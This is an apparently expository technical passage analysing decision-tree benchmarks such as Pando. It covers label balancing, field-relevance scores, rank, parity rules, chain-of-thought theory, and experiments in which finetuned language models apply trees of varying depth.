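A further experiment applied a hand-designed mortgage tree to real American loan applications from 2022. These inputs are more realistic, but their fields are correlated, a problem Pando avoids by drawing fields independently. Applicants with high incomes tend to buy expensive houses, so a model could use the property value where the tree uses income.

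### What balanced labels do to a two-question tree

Balancing the labels stops a constant answer from scoring well, but it also determines which rules can occur. At depth 2, these rules can all be listed. For example, a tree might first split the cars into new and used, then split both groups by whether the price is at most $52,500, the middle of the price range. If half the cars are new, each of the four leaves receives a quarter of the cars.

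There are 16 ways to label four leaves. Labelling one leaf "buy" gives 25% of cars that label, and labelling three gives 75%. Both percentages are outside Pando's limits, so exactly two leaves must be labelled "buy". Six of the 16 labellings meet this requirement.

| New, up to $52,500 | New, above $52,500 | Used, up to $52,500 | Used, above $52,500 | The label depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy | Buy | Don't | Don't | Condition only |
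| Don't | Don't | Buy | Buy | Condition only |
| Buy | Don't | Buy | Don't | Price only |
| Don't | Buy | Don't | Buy | Price only |
| Buy | Don't | Don't | Buy | Both |
| Don't | Buy | Buy | Don't | Both |

The last two rows are exclusive-or rules, in which the label depends on whether exactly one of two conditions is true. In the fifth row, for instance, the rule is to buy a car that is new or expensive but not both.

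The list excludes "buy if the car is new and costs at most $52,500" because only a quarter of cars would qualify. With even splits, Zhong and colleagues' procedure can't produce any depth-2 rule that joins two conditions with "and" or "or". Most people would expect such a rule from a two-item checklist, and Zhong and colleagues describe shallow trees as checklists. They acknowledge that the tree they use to illustrate the policy task is too unbalanced for the benchmark.

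Of the six remaining rules, four are easier than an ordinary checklist and two are harder. In the four easier ones, one field doesn't affect the answer, so they are depth-1 rules written as depth-2 trees. A model that has never learned to use that field loses no accuracy. The two harder ones are exclusive-or rules, in which neither field helps on its own. Half of the new cars get "buy" and so do half of the cheap ones, so the best shortcut based on one field scores 50%, compared with 75% for the rule "new and at most $52,500".

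The count changes somewhat if the two branches split on price at different points. The condition-only rules still ignore price, but the price-only rules become like the original car tree, with its limits of $60,000 and $40,000, where condition matters for cars priced between the two. This may affect very few cars, because near-median thresholds keep the two splits close together. A model that ignores condition gets half of the cars between the splits wrong, so it can still pass the 95% filter if the splits are less than $9,500 apart, a tenth of the price range.

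Questions that have no effect on the label become rarer as trees get deeper. If every branch uses the same threshold for a given field, at least one field has no effect in 12 of the 70 permitted labellings at depth 3. At depth 4, this is true of 252 of the 35,750 permitted labellings, or less than 1%.

The depth-2 list shows that a complete tree can have an idle field, although the paper says that using complete trees "ensures each planted rule depends on exactly *d* fields". To ensure this, the program would also have to reject labellings with an idle field, and neither the paper nor the guide that Zhong and colleagues published with their code mentions such a step. The released files store each planted rule and a score for how much each field affects the label, so anyone with the files can count the idle fields.

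### Deciding which fields matter

Those scores also settle which fields an investigator ought to name. To compute one, Zhong and colleagues hold all other fields fixed, draw a new value for the field in question, and check whether the label changes. They do this 10,000 times per field and count the field as relevant if the label changes more than 1% of the time. In symbols, if *T*(*x*) is the label that the tree gives to input *x*, and *x*′ is the same input with a new value for field *j*, the score is

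*s<sub>j</sub>* = P(*T*(*x*) ≠ *T*(*x*′)).

The starting input presumably varies too, since the condition of a $20,000 car would never affect its label in the car tree. Averaged over all cars, a new price changes the label about 48% of the time. Condition matters only for the 21% of cars between $40,000 and $60,000, and a random new value differs from the old one half the time, so condition scores about 10.5%. Colour scores zero, as does any field that appears in the tree but never affects the label. Investigators lose no marks for leaving such a field out, but the results still list the tree at its nominal depth.

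The 1% cut-off can exclude a field that the rule uses when thresholds are close together. With limits of $51,000 for new cars and $49,000 for used ones, the expected score for condition is 1.05%, or about 105 changes in 10,000 draws. A field needs more than 100 changes to count, so the cut-off would exclude condition roughly one time in three.

The paper describes the scores as changes in the model's output, but the guide to the code describes them as properties of the planted rule, which the model may not follow exactly. Suppose the limits for new and used cars are $5,000 apart. A car's condition then scores 2.6% and counts as relevant, but a model that ignores it can reach 97.4% accuracy and pass the filter. An investigator who correctly describes this shortcut can therefore lose marks.

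## What the depth of a tree measures

Pando's trees run from depth 1 to depth 4, but depth is only a rough guide to difficulty. A full tree of depth *d* has 2<sup>*d*</sup> leaves and 2<sup>*d*</sup> − 1 questions, so there are fifteen questions at depth 4. The number of fields grows much more slowly. Zhong and colleagues point out that a depth-4 tree uses only four fields, although its thresholds can differ from branch to branch.

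A larger tree also leaves less training data for each leaf. With 100,000 training cars, each leaf receives about 50,000 at depth 1 and 6,250 at depth 4. A question at the bottom of a depth-4 tree applies to about 12,500 cars. If it asks about price, neighbouring prices among those cars are less than $8 apart on average, so the data determine the threshold to within a few dollars. In the depth-7 tree of Cahlik and colleagues, 64 bottom questions share 2,000 inputs. Each question gets about 31, which leaves its threshold uncertain by roughly 3% of the range of values that reach it.

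### What the first question gives away

Suppose a program labels each leaf by flipping a coin, and every question splits the inputs evenly. A model could take a shortcut by learning only the question at the top of the tree and predicting the more common label on each side.

At depth 1, each side is a single leaf, so the model is always right. At depth 2, each side has two leaves. Half the time they carry the same label and the model gets the whole side right. Otherwise they differ and it gets half the side right. The average is 75%. In general, each side has *n* = 2<sup>*d*−1</sup> leaves, and for depth 2 and above the expected score is

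*A*(*d*) = 1/2 + C(*n*, *n*/2) / 2<sup>*n*+1</sup>,

where C(*n*, *n*/2) is the number of ways to choose half of the *n* leaves. This gives 1/2 + 6/32, or about 69%, at depth 3 and 1/2 + 70/512, or about 64%, at depth 4. The advantage over guessing is roughly 1/√(2π*n*), so each extra level divides it by about 1.4. By depth 7 the score is down to 55%.

Surface statistics become less useful as trees get deeper because, although the label still depends on the top field, the questions below it increasingly cancel out its average effect.

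The same formula gives the score of a model that has learned the upper part of a tree and guesses the rest, because the score depends only on how many levels are missing. A model that has not learned the last question on every path scores 75% on average, whether the tree has two levels or ten. If it has not learned the last two levels, it scores 69% on average.

Pando rejects trees whose share of "yes" labels falls outside 40% to 60%. Its leaf labels are therefore not independent, which changes the figures. The table gives average scores in per cent, assuming that each leaf receives an equal share of the inputs.

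| Depth | Constant answer, coin flips | Top question, coin flips | Constant answer, balanced | Top question, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75 | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| 2 | 69 | 75 | 50 | 67 |
| 3 | 64 | 69 | 50 | 63 |
| 4 | 60 | 64 | 54 | 60 |

Balancing lowers the top question's score but increases its gain over a constant answer. At depth 2, for example, the gain rises from 6 to 17 points.

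Individual trees vary a lot around these averages. In a third of the balanced depth-2 trees, the top question gives the right label for every car, and in the other two thirds it does no better than chance. A real model can also use whichever field predicts best, even if it isn't the one in the top question. If all branches use the same threshold for a given field, the best single field gives the right label 83% of the time on average at depth 2 and 74% at depth 3, compared with 67% and 63% for the top question.

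### Checklists and parity rules

Two rules of the same depth can differ far more than the averages for neighbouring depths. At one extreme is a checklist, a chain of questions in which one answer to each question settles the matter. Here is one of depth 4:

1. Does the car cost more than $52,500? If so, don't buy.
2. If not, is it new? If so, buy.
3. If not, does it have all-wheel drive? If so, buy.
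4. If not, is it from 2013 or later? If so, buy. Otherwise, don't buy.

A parity rule is at the other extreme. It extends the exclusive-or rules of depth 2 to more fields. The same four questions apply to every car, and the rule's output is "buy" if the number of yes answers is odd.

The checklist has four questions and five leaves. The parity rule needs the full fifteen questions and sixteen leaves, because all four answers matter for every car. If each question splits the cars evenly, price alone predicts the checklist's label 93.75% of the time, just short of Pando's 95% cut-off. Price alone predicts the parity label only 50% of the time, and even any three fields together do no better, because the fourth answer is equally likely to make the total odd or even.

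In a checklist with even splits, the first question settles half the inputs, the second settles half of what is left, and so on. A model that knows the first *k* questions scores at least 1 − 1/2<sup>*k*+1</sup>, which is 75% after one question and 87.5% after two, however long the list is. Learning part of a checklist therefore raises accuracy immediately, while learning part of a parity rule doesn't raise it until the model has learned the last field.

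Pando's random draw rarely produces either extreme. If thresholds are the same in every branch, only 128 of the 35,750 permitted labellings at depth 4 are checklists that use all four fields, and only two are parity rules over all four. At depths 2 and 3, the balance limits exclude full checklists because, with even splits, a full checklist would give at least 62.5% of inputs the same label.

### Rank

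A measure called rank tells these rules apart. Ehrenfeucht and Haussler (1989), in *Learning decision trees from random examples*, defined it for trees of yes/no questions, working from the leaves up:

- A leaf has rank 0.
- If the two branches below a question have different ranks, the question takes the higher one.
- If they have the same rank, the question's rank is one more than theirs.

The rank of a tree is the rank of its top question. The rank of a rule is the lowest rank of any tree that computes it.

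In the checklist, the last question has a leaf on each side, so its rank is 1. Each question above it has a leaf of rank 0 on one side and a branch of rank 1 on the other, so its rank is also 1. A checklist therefore has rank 1 at any depth. In the parity tree, the two branches below each question have equal rank, so the rank rises by one at every level and reaches *d* at the top. Any tree that computes parity has rank *d*, because every path must include a question about every field.

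A rule's rank is the lowest rank of any tree that computes it. The car tree from the beginning asks about condition and then about price in both branches, so the tree has rank 2. But the same rule can be written as a chain that labels a car "buy" if the price is at most $40,000, "don't buy" if it is above $60,000, and in between "buy" only if the car is new. The chain has depth 3 and rank 1, so the rule has rank 1. If the original tree instead labelled used cars "buy" only above $40,000, no single answer about condition or price would determine the label, so the rule could not be written as a chain. It would have rank 2, although its tree would have the same depth, fields and thresholds as the original.

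### Rank and written reasoning steps

Most language models are transformers, a type of neural network. They often do better on hard problems when they write out intermediate results before answering, a practice known as chain of thought. Barceló, Kozachinskiy and Steifer (2025) proved in *Ehrenfeucht-Haussler Rank and Chain of Thought* that the rank of a rule equals the minimum number of chain-of-thought steps that a transformer with only one layer needs to compute it, counting the step that produces the answer.

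The theorem is about a transformer with a single attention head that uses hard attention. At each step, the head scores all positions in the input and copies information only from the one with the highest score, whereas the heads of real models take a weighted average over many positions. The input has a fixed number of fields. There is no limit on the precision of the numbers inside the network or on how many it has at each position. The steps are lists of numbers and don't have to be readable words.

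The proof depends on a close match between hard attention and checklists. Suppose the head gives its highest scores to prices above $52,500, the next highest to "new", then to all-wheel drive, then to years from 2013 on, and the lowest to everything else. The head then copies the first item on that list that the car has, which identifies the leaf of the checklist. One step can therefore handle a checklist of any length. On a parity rule, a step that copies one field's value leaves a parity problem over the remaining fields, so *d* fields take *d* steps.

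A real model with several heads may be able to answer a depth-4 parity question in one step. Barceló and colleagues extended the theorem to several heads and found that *H* heads can cut the number of steps by at most a factor of *H*. On some problems, such as finding the position of the *k*-th 1 in a long string of bits, extra heads don't reduce the number of steps. But four heads can read four fields in a single step, and the theorem allows any calculation on what they have read, so a few heads are enough to remove the limit for trees as small as Pando's. The theorem doesn't show whether training would find the solution. The general construction in the proof would need about 177,000 numbers at each position for a rank-4 rule over ten two-valued fields.

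Adding layers does not remove the difference between checklists and parity on long inputs. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) shows that with any fixed number of layers and heads, again with hard attention, parity over *N* bits still needs a number of written steps proportional to *N*. A checklist, such as checking whether all *N* bits are one, needs no written steps, because a single head can detect a zero. In the paper's experiments with ordinary transformers and strings of up to 500 bits, the models succeeded if they wrote down the running parity at least about every third bit. These results describe how the number of written steps grows with input length, and they don't give a specific number for four fields.

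### Learning trees from random examples

A program that can compute a rule may not be able to learn it. Ehrenfeucht and Haussler introduced rank to study learning. Their main result is that, for any fixed rank, a program can learn every tree of that rank from random examples in time that grows only as a fixed power of the number of fields. "Learn" here means finding, with high probability, a rule that is right on nearly all inputs.

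Barceló and colleagues describe a version of the method that also handles fields with more than two values. For rank 1, the program looks for a field value whose examples all have the same label, such as "every car with all-wheel drive is a buy". It makes that the first question, sets those examples aside and repeats the search on the rest. For rank 2, it looks for a value whose examples fit some checklist, and so on for higher ranks. Each increase in rank adds another level of nested search, which is why the time depends so heavily on rank.

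The number of examples a learner needs also increases with rank. It depends largely on the size of the largest set of inputs that the rules can label in every possible way. *On the Number of Examples and Stages Needed for Learning Decision Trees* shows that, for rules of rank at most *r* over *n* two-valued fields, this size is exactly the sum of the binomial coefficients C(*n*, 0) to C(*n*, *r*). For ten fields, it is 11 at rank 1, 56 at rank 2, 176 at rank 3 and 386 at rank 4. A rank-4 rule may therefore need around 35 times as many examples as a rank-1 checklist, but Pando's 100,000 examples are ample for both.

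The guarantee is weaker if rank isn't fixed. A tree of rank *r* has at least 2<sup>*r*</sup> leaves, so its rank can't exceed the logarithm of its number of leaves. Ehrenfeucht and Haussler used this to learn trees of moderate size in time *n*<sup>O(log *n*)</sup>, which grows faster than any fixed power of *n* but much more slowly than an exponential.

*Weakly Learning DNF and Characterizing Statistical Query Learning Using Fourier Analysis* (Blum, Furst and colleagues, 1994) explains why most familiar methods do no better. It studies learners that can request approximate statistics, such as the share of new cars labelled "buy", but never see individual examples. It proves that when inputs are spread evenly, no such learner can efficiently learn all decision trees of moderate size, or even do slightly better than guessing on all of them. The proof needs no unproven assumptions, and it covers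 ID3, a well-known program that grows a tree by repeatedly choosing the most informative field.

Parity rules make decision trees hard to learn. Reyzin (2020) explains in *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms* that a tree with seven questions can represent a parity rule over three fields, and larger trees can represent parity rules over more. Any two different parity rules agree on exactly half of all inputs, so they are uncorrelated. An approximate statistic can match only a few of them at a time, so the learner has to work through an enormous number of candidates. ID3 struggles with parity because every field looks equally uninformative at the top of the tree.

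The examples contain all the information needed to find the rule. Each labelled example gives one equation about which fields count towards the parity, and a program can solve these equations by Gaussian elimination, the method taught in school for simultaneous equations. This method needs correct labels, and researchers widely believe that no efficient method exists when some labels are wrong. At Pando's scale, trying every combination of fields would also work if the thresholds were known, because there are only 210 ways to choose four fields out of ten. About twenty random examples would almost always rule out every parity rule except the right one.

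These hardness results are also about the worst trees, and most trees are easier. Jackson and Servedio (2004), in *Learning random log-depth decision trees under the uniform distribution*, considered trees whose depth is proportional to the logarithm of the number of fields. One of their models is close to Pando's procedure, with a complete tree, random fields and a coin flip for each leaf. They found an efficient method that learns all but a tiny fraction of such trees. It works because the correlation between any field and the label is a whole multiple of a small unit set by the depth. Fixing the field at the top of the tree leaves shallower trees and makes all the multiples even, while fixing a wrong field almost always leaves an odd multiple, so the program can tell which field is at the top.

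### Why gradient training struggles with parity

Finetuning uses gradient descent. For each batch of examples, it calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the average error, then adjusts the weights to reduce that error. Because the error is averaged over examples, gradient training resembles a learner that is given only statistics about the data. Early in training, a weight gets a useful update if something the model already computes is correlated with the label. Under a parity rule, nothing that depends on only some of the relevant fields is correlated with the label, so training has no partial success to build on.

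Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2021), in *The staircase property*, compared this with a rule that does offer partial successes. They wrote each input as +1 or −1, so that multiplying several inputs gives their parity. The parity task was to learn the product of ten particular inputs out of thirty. The staircase task was to learn the sum

*x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub> + *x*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>3</sub> + … + *x*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub>⋯*x*<sub>10</sub>,

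which ends with the same product. A five-layer network with the same training settings learned the sum almost perfectly and made no progress on the product alone. During training, it picked up the terms of the sum in order, from the shortest to the longest. Each term it had learned left only one more input to multiply in.

A function has the staircase property if, for every product of two or more inputs that it contains, it also contains the same product with one input removed. Abbe and colleagues proved that an unusual kind of network, trained one layer at a time, can efficiently learn functions with this property if they contain few enough terms and none is too weak. *Chain-of-Sketch* (2024) reports a similar order of learning in a visual task, where a model first learned to colour one point in a drawing, then its two neighbours, and so on outwards.

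The depth-4 checklist above has the staircase property. Written in the same way, it has a term for every combination of its four fields. The price term has a weight of 7/8 and all the others have weights of 1/8, so a network can learn price first and then add the exceptions. A parity rule over the same fields has only the four-field term.

Parity rules are also easier for gradient training to learn when the questions split the inputs unevenly, because, as Abbe and colleagues point out, biased inputs give these rules a staircase. If three quarters of the cars go the same way at each question, a single field predicts an exclusive-or rule 75% of the time instead of 50%, and a four-field parity rule 56% of the time. Pando's thresholds are near the median, which makes its parity-like rules as hard as possible for gradient training.

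Amiri and colleagues discuss a related measure, average sensitivity, which is the number of fields that would flip the label if changed, averaged over all inputs. It is 4 for the four-field parity rule, 1.25 for the checklist and about 2.1 for a typical balanced labelling at depth 4. They cite evidence that transformers are biased towards rules with low sensitivity. They also cite a theoretical result that on long inputs a transformer can represent a highly sensitive rule only with finely tuned weights, which training is unlikely to produce. Average sensitivity is easy to calculate from Pando's released field scores. With even splits, a random new value falls on the other side of the question half the time, so average sensitivity is twice the sum of a tree's scores.

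Writing out intermediate steps can turn a parity problem into a staircase. In *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (2024), a one-layer transformer learns to combine the relevant inputs through a series of smaller parities, each of which becomes an input to later steps. Pando's rationales come after the label, so they cannot help in this way.

How far this theory applies to finetuning is uncertain. The training needed to learn parity by gradient descent grows rapidly with the number of relevant fields, but remains manageable for any fixed number, and four is small. Abbe and colleagues also mention that specially constructed networks can learn parity by gradient descent if the batches are small enough. A pretrained language model also does not start from random weights, and may already compute some combinations of fields that a new network would have to learn.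 The theory is probably more useful for predicting which of two rules a model will find harder than for predicting the depth at which it will fail.

### What a depth curve has to hold fixed

A depth curve plots accuracy or another score against the depth of the planted tree. It is easy to misread because several other things usually change with depth.

The mix of rules is the least visible of these. If thresholds are the same in every branch, the labellings that Pando permits have the following ranks:

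| Depth | Rank 1 | Rank 2 | Rank 3 | Rank 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 2 | – | – | – |
| 2 | 4 of 6 | 2 of 6 | – | – |
| 3 | 6 of 70 | 62 of 70 | 2 of 70 | – |
| 4 | 136 of 35,750 | more than half | fewer than half | 2 of 35,750 |

At depth 2, two thirds of the rules still have rank 1, and they use only one field. At depth 3, fewer than a tenth have rank 1. A curve that stays nearly flat from depth 1 to depth 2 and then drops could just reflect the fall in the share of rank-1 rules. To separate the effects of depth and rank, a researcher could compare rules of different ranks at depth 4, and checklists of different depths.

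The second comparison conflicts with the balance rule, since short checklists with even splits produce too many labels of one kind. Moving the thresholds restores the balance. For example, "Buy if the car is new and cheap enough" gives 50% "buy" labels if each condition holds for about 71% of cars. But this makes the splits uneven, so individual fields become more informative. The researcher can't keep the rank, the balance and the splits all the same at every depth, and so has to choose which one to let vary and report how well the best single field predicts the label.

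The amount of data raises a similar problem. With a fixed training set, the number of examples per leaf falls by a factor of eight between depths 1 and 4. Keeping 6,250 examples per leaf would mean training on only 12,500 cars at depth 1, so models trained on shallow trees would get less practice with the wording and format. Plotting a curve for each choice would show whether the difference matters.

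In Pando, depth is also the nominal number of fields in the rule. As depth rises from 1 to 4, the number of fields the tree leaves out falls from nine to six, and the model has to combine more pieces of information from the sentence. A drop in accuracy with depth would therefore point to trouble combining fields. In Cahlik and colleagues' design, the number of fields stays at two and greater depth adds thresholds, so the same drop would point to trouble locating many thresholds.

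The same score can mean different things at different depths. A score of 75% is poor on a balanced depth-2 tree whose best single field is always right, but on a four-field parity rule it means the model has found something that can't be worked out from any three fields. Plotting the accuracy of the best constant answer and the best single field next to the model's accuracy shows this difference. It also matters whether the model could write out intermediate steps before answering, because a rule that takes four sequential steps is a different task for a model that has to answer at once.

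## How well models apply trees of increasing depth

A model that answers immediately has to work through the whole tree without writing down any steps. Cahlik and colleagues measured how much this matters on their random tree of depth 7, where reaching an answer takes seven questions about two numbers. They finetuned five open language models on 2,000 inputs and tested them on 200 new ones. The models are small and old by current standards, so the differences between ways of answering matter more than the exact percentages.

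### Direct answers and written paths

Cahlik and colleagues trained the models to respond in three formats. For the input 0.923 and 0.252, which the tree labels 0, these are:

- **Direct answer:** the label alone.
- **Full path:** all seven comparisons in order, each with its threshold and result, and then the label. The first entry records that "0.923 < 0.3562" is false.
- **Compressed path:** only the seven results and the label, written as 0,0,0,1,1,1,0,0. The thresholds don't appear.

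In one setup, separate models learned direct answers and full paths. In another, a single model learned both and gave whichever the user asked for. In the last setup, the model wrote a compressed path before giving either. The table shows the percentage of each type of response that ended in the right label.

| Model | Direct, trained separately | Direct, trained jointly | Full path, trained separately | Full path, trained jointly | Direct, after compressed path |
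|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 47.5 | 47.5 | 97.5 | 98.5 | 74.5 |
| Mistral NeMo | 52.5 | 45.0 | 98.5 | 98.5 | 83.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 53.0 | 50.0 | 98.5 | 99.5 | 84.5 |
| Zephyr SFT | 56.5 | 47.5 | 100 | 97.5 | 87.5 |
| Phi-4 | 56.5 | 52.0 | 95.5 | 98.5 | 71.5 |

A model that guesses will usually score between 43% and 57% on 200 test inputs, and all ten direct scores fall in that range. A model that had learned only the top question would average about 55% on trees of this depth, so the scores don't show that the models learned even that. But the full paths almost always ended in the right label.

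The last column in effect measures the compressed paths, because each one already ends with a label that the model only has to copy. Cahlik and colleagues checked this by flipping digits in the compressed paths of Llama 3 8B, and almost all the changes carried over into the answers and full paths that followed. Copying also explains why the accuracy of Llama's full paths dropped from 98.5% to 74.5% when a compressed path came first. The model repeated the earlier mistakes instead of working through the comparisons again.

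### Where the paths go wrong

Cahlik and colleagues also scored each step of Llama's compressed paths. The table shows each step's score and the average number of training inputs that reach a question at that level of the tree.

| Step | Training inputs per question | Correct results (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 99.5 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 3 | 500 | 99.0 |
| 4 | 250 | 96.0 |
| 5 | 125 | 89.5 |
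| 6 | 63 | 83.0 |
| 7 | 31 | 74.5 |

Cahlik and colleagues attribute the wrong labels to mistakes that accumulate along the path. This explains part of the error, since a wrong turn leads to the wrong next question. But if every step had the first step's error rate, seven steps would lower accuracy by only about 3.5 percentage points. The later questions must also be harder than the first, and the most obvious difference is that the model has far fewer examples of them.

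The figures probably overstate how well the model applies the trees. Accuracy is higher at step 2 than at step 1, so a path that has already gone wrong can still count as correct at a later step if the result happens to match. At most 74.5% of the paths were correct from start to finish, and the true share is probably lower.

Full paths describe the same seven steps but avoid most of these errors. They include the thresholds, so the model can recall a number and compare it with the input. In a compressed path, it has to give the result of the comparison without first writing the threshold. Cahlik and colleagues also suspect that compressed paths are less accurate because they lack detail.

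In a repeat of the experiment with Mistral 7B on trees of several depths, accuracy tended to fall as the trees got deeper, and full paths usually stayed the most accurate. This decline is hard to interpret for direct answers, because deeper trees also leave fewer examples per leaf and make the top question a worse predictor of the label.

### The mortgage tree

Direct answers did much better on Cahlik and colleagues' hand-designed mortgage tree. Each application has eight fields, including income, age and the size of the loan relative to the property's value. The path printed in their paper has only four questions. Direct answers were right for 81% to 86.5% of applications, full paths for 93.5% to 99.5%, and answers after a compressed path for 97% to 100%.

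The direct scores may be evidence of a partly learned rule, but we can't tell without knowing what share of applications the tree approves, which Cahlik and colleagues don't report. If the tree approves 83%, a model that always answers "issued" would score 83% without having learned any of the rule.

The ten models' scores differed on the same test set, so they can't all have answered "issued" every time, and most of them probably took some account of the application. But the scores are close enough that the models could all have had the same underlying accuracy, which would fit a shortcut based on one or two fields. To tell whether the models learned more than that, a researcher would need to know the share of approvals and the accuracy of the best single field.

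### Why a model can write the path but not give the answer

On the depth-7 tree, the jointly trained models could write out every comparison, but their direct answers were no better than guesses. A model's direct answer matched the label it reached by writing out the full path only 44% to 51% of the time.

One explanation is that a full path contains the tree's thresholds to four decimal places, while a label is a single digit that doesn't show which comparisons led to it. Even a question at the bottom of the tree appears in about 31 training paths. This could easily explain why models trained only on paths did better than models trained only on labels. It doesn't fully explain the joint models' results, because those models had learned the thresholds well enough to write the paths.

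Perhaps the models could use the thresholds only in the format they had learned them in. This would resemble the failure described earlier, in which a model finetuned on sentences that gave a name followed by a description couldn't supply the name from the description.

The problem is more finetuning's failure to extract information from the data than a lack of data. The 2,000 training inputs average only about 16 per leaf across 128 leaves, but if they are spread evenly, copying the label of the nearest training input should be right roughly nine times out of ten. Training was also short, since one pass through 2,000 labels in batches of four gives only 500 updates.

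Cahlik and colleagues' experiment with a simpler rule suggests that the amount of training doesn't fully explain the results on trees. This rule multiplies each of eight numbers by a fixed weight, adds the results and gives the label 1 if the total is positive. With the same number of inputs and direct answers only, Mistral NeMo reached 89% and Mistral 7B reached 83%, while the other three models reached at most 62%. So 2,000 labels can be enough for some of these models to learn a numerical rule, at least one with a single boundary between the two labels.

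Joint training lowered those two scores to 53% and 55.5%, so learning to write explanations seems to have interfered with learning to answer directly. Labels are much shorter than explanations, so they may have had little influence on the training updates. The joint models are therefore weaker evidence that knowing the thresholds isn't enough.

The tree may also require too many steps in a row. Each question depends on the answer to the one before, and a model does a fixed amount of computation before it produces the next token. If the model writes down a result, it can use that result as input to the next step.

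However, a network can apply a tree of any depth in three stages, instead of taking one step per question. It can make all 127 comparisons at once, check for each leaf whether every comparison on its path came out the right way, and give the label of the one leaf that passes. Deeper trees still need more parallel computation, though. The difficulty therefore more likely lies in learning this procedure from labels than in carrying it out.

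Weak training and uninformative labels seem enough to explain the near-chance answers, but the experiment can't rule out a limit on steps. A more direct test would be to finetune on many more labels for the same tree and see whether the direct answers improve.

### Direct answers to depth-4 trees

Pando provides evidence that models can apply at least four questions without writing anything first. Most of the models Zhong and colleagues trained passed their 95% filter, even at depth 4. These models have two billion parameters, while the smallest of Cahlik and colleagues' models has seven billion, so model size alone is unlikely to explain the failure at depth 7.

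The difference in data is much larger. Pando's models had 50 times as many training inputs as Cahlik and colleagues' models and, because the trees are smaller, at least 400 times as many per leaf. Cahlik and colleagues would have needed 800,000 inputs to match the number per leaf. The tasks also differ in the number of fields and the placement of thresholds, so the comparison can't show which difference matters most.

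Wang and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison between depths. They took 80 of Pando's car trees, 20 at each depth, and trained new models on them using direct preference optimisation, which raises the probability of the right answer relative to the wrong one. They first used the same default settings for every tree and counted how many models reached 95%.

| Depth | Examples per leaf | Trees learned at default settings | Average accuracy of best single field (%) | Trees that one field reproduces exactly |
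|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50,000 | 20 of 20 | 100 | 20 |
| 2 | 25,000 | 19 of 20 | 82.8 | 10 |
| 3 | 12,500 | 17 of 20 | 80.3 | 2 |
| 4 | 6,250 | 7 of 20 | 70.5 | 0 |

The remaining 17 models also reached 95% when Wang and colleagues changed the learning rate or let the model move further from its starting point, while keeping the training data and the number of updates the same. The sharp drop at depth 4 was therefore not a limit on what the model could learn. A poor score at one setting may only mean that training changed the model too little for it to learn that tree, which is another reason for caution about the depth-7 results.

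The last two columns, which Wang and colleagues calculated from 100 inputs per tree, show how much easier some trees are than their depth suggests. Half of the depth-2 trees and two of the depth-3 trees are really rules about one field. One of those depth-3 trees depends only on whether the car is used.

This doesn't fully explain the pattern of failures. The accuracy of the best single field falls more between depths 1 and 2 than between depths 3 and 4, yet only one tree failed at depth 2. Comparing the thirteen depth-4 trees that failed at first with the seven that didn't would show whether the trees that failed were mainly ones that no single field approximates well.

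Learning deeper trees also did more damage to the models' other abilities. Wang and colleagues tested the original Pando models on MT-Bench, in which another language model grades conversational answers. The base model scored 7.5, while the finetuned models averaged 6.7 at depth 1 and 5.9 at depth 4, although they had all trained on the same number of examples. This may be because fitting a more complex rule required larger changes to the model.

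### Earlier work on trees in the prompt

In an earlier experiment, a model also gave direct answers for depth-4 trees, but it inferred each tree from examples in the prompt instead of storing it in its weights. In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer from scratch to do this, with a new tree in each prompt. Every question in these trees asks whether one of twenty numbers is positive, and each of the sixteen leaves holds a number instead of a yes or no. The model had to predict the number for a new input.

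With 100 examples in the prompt, or about six per leaf, the model's squared error was 0.12 on a scale where always predicting zero gives 1. Two standard methods did much worse on the same examples. Greedy tree learning, which picks the best question at each step, had an error of 0.80, and XGBoost, which combines many trees, had 0.62. When Garg and colleagues gave these methods only the sign of each number, so that they no longer had to search for thresholds, the errors fell to 0.50 and 0.31.

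The comparison favours the transformer, which had trained for 500,000 steps on trees of this kind and could learn what they are typically like. The other methods had only the 100 examples. Even so, the transformer inferred a tree and applied it without writing out any steps, though not perfectly.

Cahlik and colleagues first trained language models on many other random trees, then put 20 examples from a depth-7 tree, with full paths, in the prompt. Accuracy was 49% to 53.5% with direct answers and 67% to 70% with full paths. Twenty examples can reach at most 20 of the tree's 128 leaves, so even a perfect learner would often have had to guess.

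### Longer chains and other nested rules

Recent studies of other rules help separate the effects of depth and data. Long and colleagues trained their small model to predict the final state of an artificial world after a series of actions, without writing the states in between. When the training examples had 1, 4, 8 or 16 actions, the model averaged 99.0% on tests of those lengths. When all the examples had 16 actions, it averaged 64.4% on the same tests, despite training with the same number of examples and updates. The two models were almost equal on series of 16 actions, but the second was 59.4 percentage points worse on single actions.

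This makes it less likely that seven steps are simply too many for a direct answer. The tasks aren't equivalent, though, because an action may affect only part of the world, while each answer in a decision tree determines the next question. The result also suggests a disadvantage of training on full trees. Every path has the same length, so the model has no short cases to learn from first. A checklist has many short cases because its first question is enough to determine the answer for many inputs.

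Long and colleagues also varied the data while keeping the rules and the number of updates fixed. With 20 types of action, increasing the number of distinct starting examples from 50 to 1,600 raised the share of next states the model predicted exactly from 20.8% to 46.3%. Cahlik and colleagues' models might therefore have improved more from new inputs than from repeated passes over the same 2,000.

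Writing out steps doesn't always help a model. Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026), in *Boule or Baguette?*, finetuned language models to judge whether statements in logic are true. Some models answered directly, and others wrote a proof first. The models trained on statements with proofs up to the median length and were tested on statements that needed longer ones.

Writing proofs usually helped on two broad collections of statements with fairly short proofs, but it hurt on two narrower ones. It hurt most on versions of the pigeonhole principle, which holds that if there are more pigeons than holes, some hole must contain at least two pigeons. These statements need very long proofs, and a model with seven billion parameters was up to 50 percentage points more accurate on them when it answered directly than when it wrote proofs.

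The written proofs may have been too long for the models to finish. Tong and colleagues found that models that wrote proofs made fewer ordinary mistakes but often failed to reach an answer. Cahlik and colleagues' models didn't have this problem, because every path had seven steps in both training and testing. Their results support writing out steps when the path is short and of a familiar length, as it is in Pando's trees.

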